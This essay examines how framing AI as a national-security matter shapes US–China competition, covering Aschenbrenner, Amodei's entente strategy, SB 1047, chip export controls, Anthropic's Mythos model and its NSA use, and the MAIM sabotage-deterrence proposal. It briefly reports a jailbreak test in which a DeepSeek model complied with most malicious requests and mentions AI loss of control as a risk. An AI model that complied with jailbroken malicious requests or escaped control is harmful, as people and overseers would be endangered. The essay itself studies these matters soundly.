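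Another objection is the risk of war. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. If Chinese leaders believed this and saw an American project nearing completion, they might attack before it was finished. The same fear could instead lead to a bargain, since neither side can be sure of winning and neither yet has the weapon to give up, whereas in 1946 the United States already had the atomic bomb. Both possibilities depend on Aschenbrenner's claim about deterrence. If James Fearon is right that AGI would not free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation, China would have less reason to strike first, and America would gain less from its lead.

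The critic also called the essay self-fulfilling. On Aschenbrenner's own estimates, the computers needed for superintelligence would be so expensive that only a government convinced of a threat to national survival would pay for them. Without that belief, the critic argued, AGI would arrive much later and a pause would require fairly little sacrifice. Events have not supported this part of the argument, since private companies have paid for most frontier development without waiting for a state emergency. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. Fast progress has not required the kind of securitization the critic feared, so avoiding securitization would not have delayed AGI as much as the critic hoped.

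Defenders of Aschenbrenner objected that a global agreement to stop developing superintelligence would be unstable. The critic accepted this as the strongest argument against a moratorium in humanity's name, but did not agree that it made national securitization the best course. Governments could still use technical standards, model tests, legal duties on developers and scientific reports, none of which requires an emergency. They could also take precautions under risk logic, or even treat superintelligence as a danger to all of humanity without signing a treaty. Aschenbrenner had to show that these options would fail too, but he barely discussed them.

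The logic of this answer is persuasive, but it assumes that ordinary regulation has enough political support. One reader doubted this because Donald Trump was then running for president with JD Vance, who seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. They thought that national-security officials might be the only people able to change Republican minds. The critic replied that Republicans cared about other things too. The reader wanted only outreach to security officials, not a new Manhattan Project, but expected the outreach to lead to one more or less inevitably. The reader thus accepted much of the critics' prediction about where the national-security framing would lead, but still preferred it to having no influence.

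The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary regulation can continue under a national-security framing. The critic thought a push for supremacy would displace it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives a reason: once policymakers equate American leadership in AI with national security, a choice between several reasonable rules becomes a yes-or-no question about national survival.

### Treating only some capabilities as security matters

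Protecting the nation and protecting humanity overlap more than the dispute over *Situational Awareness* suggests. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, observes that the two are often intertwined, since a nation cannot survive the collapse of civilisation. A national-security document can also treat AI itself as a danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in its chapter on why AI is pivotal for national security, lists loss of control alongside strategic competition and terrorism.

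A middle position that starts from this overlap took shape after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Its supporters think it is probably too late to keep AI out of national security altogether. They would limit the security label to particular capabilities and practices, and leave general progress in AI to ordinary politics. The label might cover models that help people make biological weapons, the open release of models above some level of capability, and the connection of AI to weapons systems, but not most commercial and scientific uses.

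These supporters' main example of a missed opportunity is the American reaction to DeepSeek's R1. Anyone could download the model, and officials could have used its release to argue for a general rule against publishing the weights of very dangerous models, including American ones. Instead, much of the debate focused on DeepSeek's nationality. They believe this put more pressure on China to do without American technology and produced no general rule about open release.

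Supporters of selective securitization accept some export controls on hardware, provided that Washington also pursues shared rules and ways to verify them. They object mainly to treating every Chinese advance as a threat, because that encourages a race over capabilities that endanger nobody.

As a precedent, they cite the distinction between strategic nuclear weapons, which can devastate a whole country, and tactical ones, which are meant for the battlefield. They believe it allowed governments to regulate tactical weapons strictly while keeping strategic ones for deterrence. The main treaties between Washington and Moscow did roughly the reverse, limiting strategic weapons and leaving most tactical ones alone. Even so, the treaties show that rivals can agree to limit one category of weapon without settling everything else.

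AI is harder to divide into harmless and dangerous uses. A general-purpose model that explains virology to students may also help someone who wants to make a virus, and the same chips can train a model for either purpose. A selective policy is therefore easier to apply to a finished model, which testers can check for a specific dangerous ability, than to chips or research. Open release makes this harder, because users can modify the model after the tests.

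Public opinion may help to keep the security label narrow. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist threat stories about AI they know from daily life, because their own experience competes with the story, and that they are less resistant to warnings about distant, unfamiliar systems. If this is right, officials would struggle to present a homework assistant as a threat to the nation but could quite easily present an unreleased frontier model as one. The paper also counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a case of successful securitization. Those limits apply to people because of their nationality, whether or not their work involves a dangerous capability. A selective policy would have to prevent the security label from spreading in this way.

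## How arguments for safety become arguments for beating China

If the security label spreads too far, it probably does so first in American politics, before any Chinese official reacts. As critics roughly describe it, a safety advocate warns that advanced AI is dangerous, then adds that the danger would be greater if China developed it first, to win over officials who care little about AI accidents. Opponents of safety rules can then repeat the part about China and drop the rest.

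Washington is receptive to such arguments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, on what she calls an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article also reports that when Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Bessent's statement makes safety more about which country writes the rules than about how AI systems behave.

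### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has connected safety to a lead for democracies in AI in more detail than most people in the industry. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries until it had a clear advantage, even a temporary one. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition than continuing it.

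His reason was mainly political. He saw nothing in the technology that would favour democracy, and he thought AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate".

Amodei makes the argument at greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Dictators now depend on people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove the limits imposed by what those people are willing to do. A country with a large advantage in AI could also overpower others, and Amodei, unlike James Fearon, is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter it from doing so. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, the leader might become very hard to catch. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state, but he also worries about democratic governments and AI companies.

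Amodei thinks stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. But denying those countries chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness*. Amodei admits that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead.

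In *2028* (2026), Anthropic shares Aschenbrenner's fear that a close race would erode caution, and adds that governments would hesitate to regulate. It wants America to lead by 12 to 24 months, and expects safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American reference models. The result could equally support minimum safeguards on every model, but Anthropic uses it to argue for keeping China behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policy it recommends would help its business.

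Critics have attacked several parts of this reasoning. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls the argument strange, since Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. A government can repress its own citizens without threatening anyone else's. Amodei answers that a big enough advantage would make conquest possible, but most of his evidence about China concerns surveillance and propaganda, which is little help in judging whether Beijing wants to conquer anyone. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices.

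Safety advocates also disagree about racing. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, calls the entente strategy of racing China fundamentally flawed and contrary to American national-security interests.

Amodei wants both safety rules and a lead over adversaries. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. The same essay calls for a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries.

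But he can't make his allies accept both halves. In January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's proposals for export controls and "judicious regulation", and he blamed the trillions of dollars to be made from AI. If he is right, the China argument had not yet done much for safety, but his version of it had not come to dominate American policy either.

### The China argument against safety rules

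In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Fortune (2024) reported the same claim from other opponents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, dismissed their complaints as nonsense and called SB 1047 a "light touch, basic safety bill".

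In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that it was "the worst time" to impose new burdens because Chinese companies were rapidly catching up. It also warned that developers might leave for other states or countries, including China. But China was a fairly small part of its case. The letter doesn't mention China in its list of the bill's seven main flaws, which include vague wording, criminal penalties and costs for start-ups. Another listed flaw is that the bill favoured closed models over open-source ones, which Chinese companies can download as easily as American companies can.

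In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) accepted that frontier models raised the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It argued that because these dangers were national-security matters, the federal government should handle them instead of California. It added that a federal framework would help America keep its advantage over countries like China.

OpenAI had thus turned a claim about danger into a reason to oppose a safety bill. It did support some federal action, including a bill to give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing. But Congress had passed no binding safety rules for frontier models, so without SB 1047, safety would still depend mostly on the companies' voluntary commitments. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of his bill.

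The bill's supporters also used security arguments, so the dispute was partly over what national security required. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from the senator's office, lists among the bill's backers Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) calls the investors' campaign a "winning crusade". But in his veto message, Newsom relied mainly on a different objection, that the bill singled out large and expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The China argument was part of a successful campaign, but this doesn't show that it decided the outcome.

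The argument became more prominent in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason for proposals that were not safety measures: building data centres faster, increasing the government's use of AI, and loosening copyright restrictions on training data.

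The resulting AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction, more government purchases of AI (especially by the Pentagon) and pressure on states not to regulate. It also directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and calls for suppliers to federally funded research institutions to screen synthetic DNA orders. Defenders of the national-security framing can fairly cite these provisions as safety work that survived under an administration hostile to regulation, but the plan contains nothing like SB 1047's general duties on developers.

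### Whether deregulation buys security

Much of this rests on the belief that removing safety rules makes a country safer, which the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he accepts that AI is a national-security problem but argues that the belief is true only if three assumptions hold: a lead gained by deregulation will last, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the extra speed adds more to security than the lost oversight takes away.

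Abiri disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that abolished its safety rules to gain a few months would soon lose the advantage but might not get the rules back. This is also a problem for Amodei, because his buffer is no help if it disappears before anyone can use it. Anthropic would reply that Chinese companies stayed close largely by evading export controls and copying American models, so tighter enforcement could make the lead last.

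Abiri's evidence on innovation is weaker. He reports that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and help companies plan, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. A rule that delayed the release of a frontier model by several months might hurt competitiveness more, because rivals improve so quickly.

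On the third assumption, he argues that weaker oversight would soon leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, later make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually encourage companies to deploy AGI that nobody could control. A faster American developer would not protect Americans from any of these dangers, and might supply the tools for them. The argument is strongest for biological weapons, since a terrorist could misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one. It is less convincing where the danger is a hostile state with better AI, because a lead might help there.

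Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Legislators don't always accept it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose more about their safety work, all with Anthropic's support.

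### Who gains from predicting securitization

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht focuses on people who predict that national-security agencies will soon take a leading role in AI. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, treating it as a matter of degree that increases whenever control over AI moves from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security agencies.

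He argues that several groups gain from predicting a government takeover, even if many of them sincerely believe it. Leading AI companies could build close relations with the government and invest in security that new competitors couldn't match. Defence contractors could win long-term business. Safety advocates could reach Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product but might agree to make a strategic weapon more reliable. Others predict a takeover just as a vivid way of saying that AI will soon be very powerful.

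Leicht was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which brought these interests together. Its three authors were Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety advocate; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Scale AI had just won a defence contract, and Wang had marked Trump's inauguration by telling him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War".

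The prediction is self-fulfilling because people in AI policy watch one another. When influential companies and writers treat securitization as certain, smaller organisations rewrite their proposals to suit the policy they expect. Funders pay for more security work, and officials hear more security arguments. Policy then becomes more securitized, partly because people prepared for it, and fewer people ask whether securitization is a good idea.

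Leicht thought in March 2025 that the trend was much weaker than the talk suggested. The Pentagon spent only a tiny share of its budget on AI contracts. When Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in compute for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, although OpenAI stressed the geopolitical ones. Private investors were already paying for frontier models, so the government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb. Many of Trump's technology allies also wanted the state to stay out.

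He gives five reasons to resist rapid securitization. It would exclude outside experts and voters from decisions, would be nearly impossible to reverse, and would raise the risk of conflict by leaving other countries without access to the best AI. It could also damage a successful commercial industry and make AI less safe, because military competition encourages cutting corners. Safety advocates who adopt the language of national security might therefore weaken their own cause.

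Leicht explains well why people with different aims would converge on the same language, but he has less evidence that this convergence changed policy. Showing that would require examples of organisations that altered their proposals because they expected securitization, and of officials who then acted on those proposals. A real rise in AI's military importance would produce many of the same speeches and contracts. Leicht concedes this and says he may be wrong about how urgent the security case is.

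### Two institutes change their names

Leicht joked about organisations adjusting their message: "Quick, rename the safety institute!" Britain had already renamed its own in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

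In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre would still test models for cyber and biological risks, but it would also help resist what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

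The British change shows that a government can move from "safety" to "security" without making victory over China its purpose. In Washington, the new name came with a mandate to promote American companies. The same word accompanied rather different policies, which suggests that each government's politics mattered more than the word. Both bodies kept testing frontier models. An institute with "safety" in its title might have fared worse under Trump, but nobody can tell how much of the American institute's work the new name protected.

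### What framing experiments have found

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the events that prompted it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one on AI in June 2018, in a survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three messages: that America should stay ahead of China, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that humanity had a common interest in cooperation. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race.

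On average, people mildly agreed with both statements, and the message about staying ahead made little difference to either answer. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment. This counts against the idea that reading race language once makes the public more hawkish. However, years of repetition from trusted politicians could have a larger effect than one paragraph in a survey, and American views of China have changed since 2018. The experiment also didn't measure views on safety regulation or test a national-security message that didn't mention China.

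In late 2010, Teresa Myers and colleagues tested a security message of that broader kind by giving 1,127 Americans a news article that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce hope and other emotions consistent with support for action. The security article seemed to anger some people who already doubted climate change, although they were among those such a message was supposed to persuade. If AI is similar, security language may be a poor way to win over sceptical voters. It could still persuade members of Congress or defence officials, the audience most safety advocates have in mind.

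### Who used the China argument first

Safety advocates' opponents mostly used the China argument first, which suggests they did not get it from the advocates. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was defending the company after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data, which had nothing to do with AI safety. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen argued, in an essay against safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. The campaign against SB 1047 ended before *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in October 2024.

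An earlier case is more ambiguous. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman was then leading an organisation founded to build AGI safely, so he was using the claim to support both a safety project and a funding request.

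People worried about catastrophic AI risk later helped raise the perceived stakes of competing with China. Under President Biden, some officials came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance, so losing to China would mean far more than losing customers. Transformer traces part of that thinking to research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, and the article's account does not flatter it.

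The Trump administration kept the goal of beating China but largely discarded that reasoning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Their position is closer to Zuckerberg's in 2018 than to Amodei's, and they could have reached it even if no safety advocate had mentioned China.

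Safety advocates may have made the China argument against regulation harder to answer, though they probably did not create it. An advocate who agrees that falling behind China would be a disaster can no longer dismiss comparisons with it as irrelevant. Each proposed rule then leads to a dispute over how much it would slow American companies, and those companies have most of the information needed to settle it.

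## How American safety measures look from Beijing

The national-security framing can intensify the race by changing what Congress and American companies do. It can also do so if measures that Americans regard as precautions lead Chinese officials to take measures of their own. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind, and both can end up in more danger although neither wanted a conflict.

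### Why precautions can look like preparations for attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the problem in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argued that the dilemma varies in severity from one period to another, and is worse when attacking is easier than defending or when a state can't tell whether its rival's preparations are for attack or defence. Neighbours can see that a line of fortresses is only for defence, but a large mobile army could also invade, so they have to allow for that.

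Jervis also wrote that leaders who arm only to protect themselves tend to assume, mistakenly, that the rival knows this. When the rival arms in response, the leaders take it as proof of aggression.

In AI, defensive and offensive steps are often hard to tell apart. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers have to let it try, so a good safety test also measures how useful the model would be as a weapon. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. Limits on chips are also ambiguous, because they slow both military and medical AI. A list of flaws in a widely used program helps the program's owner fix them and anyone else exploit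 them.

It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier than defence. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that reports of software vulnerabilities had reached record levels since June, but nobody had yet observed a matching rise in cyberattacks.

The theory applies best to states that mainly want to be safe. If one state wants dominance for its own sake, the other has good reason to be afraid, and gentler language would only hide the problem. The 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the goal of global dominance in AI, so a Chinese official who fears American aims may be responding to that stated goal.

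### Chip controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, mainly citing their use in modernising the Chinese armed forces. But people worried about catastrophic AI risk also had some part in the policy. *Transformer*, drawing on a *WIRED* report, traces key work on the controls to several officials who had overlapped at a Washington research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford.

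A year later the administration tried to close gaps in the rules. It extended the limits on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

Safety became part of the stated purpose of American export controls in January 2025, when the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered most of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations". Chinese companies could not qualify by accepting these mitigations, so Beijing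 had a fairly good reason to regard American safety standards as a test that China could not pass.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. In January 2026 it also relaxed an older restriction. Officials had, by default, refused applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that they would now consider each case. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that the United States had enough supply, and an independent American laboratory had to check each shipment.

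As a further safeguard against misuse, the rule in the Federal Register requires applicants to list any remote users of the chips who are in China or belong to a Chinese parent company. An American official could see this as ordinary customer screening, but a Chinese company would be giving a rival government a list of its customers.

The policy then tightened again. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence wherever they were located (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to "American super intelligence technology". CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The department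 also required licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that traders would divert the chips to China.

The rule's supporters in Congress based their case on rivalry with China rather than on safety. In a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called China "our foremost enemy" and said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

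Chinese officials replied the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accusing the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry added that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

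Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, and a government that wants chips would say such things whether or not it felt threatened. Sun Chenghao, a scholar of international security at Tsinghua University, put the same concern more mildly. He told AFP that China worries "security" may be "used as a tool to restrict its technological development", in a story Gulf News ran as *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

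China has sometimes retaliated as well as complained. In December 2024, a day after an earlier round of American chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, put six American organisations on a countermeasures list and opened a national-security review of imported printers and copiers. But China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) shows that the August measures were mainly a response to the American telecommunications regulator's restrictions on products such as routers, drones and submarine cables.

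In August the commerce ministry complained that the United States had overstretched the concept of national security, and Guo made almost the same complaint in November. Nobody had defended the limits on routers as an AI safety measure. This suggests that Beijing objects to the loss of trade and technology, and would have objected to the chip controls however the United States had described them.

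In January 2026, Washington made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China while still describing AI as a race. This also counts against a simple version of the critics' claim, since race language does not automatically lead to wider restrictions, especially when American companies want the sales.

### The NSA and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It considered the model too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave more than 40 organisations access to a preview version so they could strengthen their defences.

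In early June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (summarised in Paganini 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). Two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model.

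*Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) summarises in Russian a broader account that the *New York Times* published in August. The NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally. It was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official defended the work, comparing complete withdrawal from Mythos to unilateral disarmament.

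Project Glasswing itself had alarmed Chinese experts. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in Beijing in June. According to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), Zhou complained that American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems for flaws while China could not even look at the model. He wanted a Chinese equivalent for "reciprocal strategic deterrence", like that between nuclear-armed states.

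Zhou said his company, 360, had already started. Titcomb (2026) reports in *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’* that 360 had built a system called Tulongfeng. Zhou admitted it was less powerful than Mythos but thought it could match Mythos when combined with the company's other tools. He sells cybersecurity, so he gains from both raising the alarm and offering a remedy. But other organisations moved in the same direction. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security firms and leading state universities building up defensive and offensive capabilities.

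Senior officials were more guarded in public. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that they privately feared the model could become an offensive weapon. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that put China's critical infrastructure at risk. Martin points out that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

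This comes close to Jervis's worst case. Anthropic restricted Mythos to keep it from criminals and other attackers, and gave it to defenders first. Zhou saw the restriction as part of the threat because it left the tool in American hands. The reports about the NSA then made his suspicion much easier to believe.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) attributes some of Beijing's distrust of American safety measures to Anthropic's arguing for safety rules and for a lead over China together. As the warnings about danger become more convincing, they strengthen the case for American controls on China and give Beijing more reason to regard American AI companies as part of a national-security project. Chinese officials may then treat a safety standard as another way to shut China out.

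The framing could plausibly do harm this way, but the Mythos case doesn't isolate its effect. Any government would worry about a rival having a model that finds flaws so quickly. The NSA would have wanted the model even if Anthropic had never mentioned China, and the foreign ministry's main grievance against the agency predates Mythos. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese officials, who announced in October 2025 that they had evidence of an NSA attack on the National Time Service Center, still cite the attack as preparation for large-scale sabotage.

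China was also acting on its own initiative. Martin mentions leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

Relations between Anthropic and the American state were in fact poor. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version of the model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Jervis observed elsewhere that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and centralised than it is. The NSA's reported plan for new organisations focused on AI and China will probably strengthen that impression in Beijing. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *NSA’s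 reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’* (2026) warned that American cyber operations against China could steadily erode trust.

AFP reported in September that fear of AI hacking was also leading Beijing to see the dangers of AI differently, which helps the case for the national-security framing. Sun thought both powers were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks, which made cooperation more urgent. AI's hacking capability, which encouraged Zhou to ask for a deterrent, also gave the two governments something to discuss at their 2026 summits.

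### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, accepts that each country will fear the other's progress and proposes using that fear as a deterrent. Its central idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage it before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so none should make the attempt.

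"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how rivals could stop a state's attempt to dominate AI. They could begin by spying on the project and then covertly disrupt the training of its models. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. The paper argues that the major powers are already more or less able to do this to one another. It recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

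"Superintelligence Strategy" aims to prevent both a sudden shift of power and a loss of control caused by haste. It opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would see one coming and respond. Its approach would let each country deter the other, so it is not simply a call for the United States to win. But it also recommends keeping advanced chips from adversaries and making the United States more competitive, and those proposals would look much more familiar in Beijing.

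Chinese officials do not appear to have responded to MAIM in public, but their complaints about the NSA give some idea of how they might. To be able to sabotage a data centre at short notice, a state has to find the centre's weak points in advance and perhaps plant software there. The foreign ministry already describes that kind of access to the time service as preparation for large-scale destruction. An American team that got into a Chinese computing centre to enforce MAIM would look the same as one preparing for war.

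MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait. Under MAIM a state has to act before its rival finishes a project, relying on intelligence about how far the project has got. AI progress is fairly continuous and much of it happens in software, so there may be no obvious point at which an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. Governments that fear sabotage would also have reason to hide their data centres or protect them more heavily, which would make their progress even harder to judge.

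The paper's defenders can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it, and that open rules are safer than improvised ones. This is a good argument if both governments share the paper's view of superintelligence. But if Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, it has little reason to attack an American project and may not understand why Washington is threatening a Chinese one.

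### Whether China is racing towards AGI

Chinese state plans give little support to the idea of a national race to AGI. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, largely to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI". The state has also made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a government-led AGI project would probably need.

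Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile" than a "god-in-a-box". He added that recent jumps in capability had made the subject a higher priority for the government.

Chinese companies also invest less in AI than American ones, although the usual comparisons are rough. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI, but Zhipu is small by Chinese standards. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is still well below what the largest American companies spend.

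Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, for example, think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. But American companies have to compete with what Chinese companies release, regardless of how the Five-Year Plan describes it.

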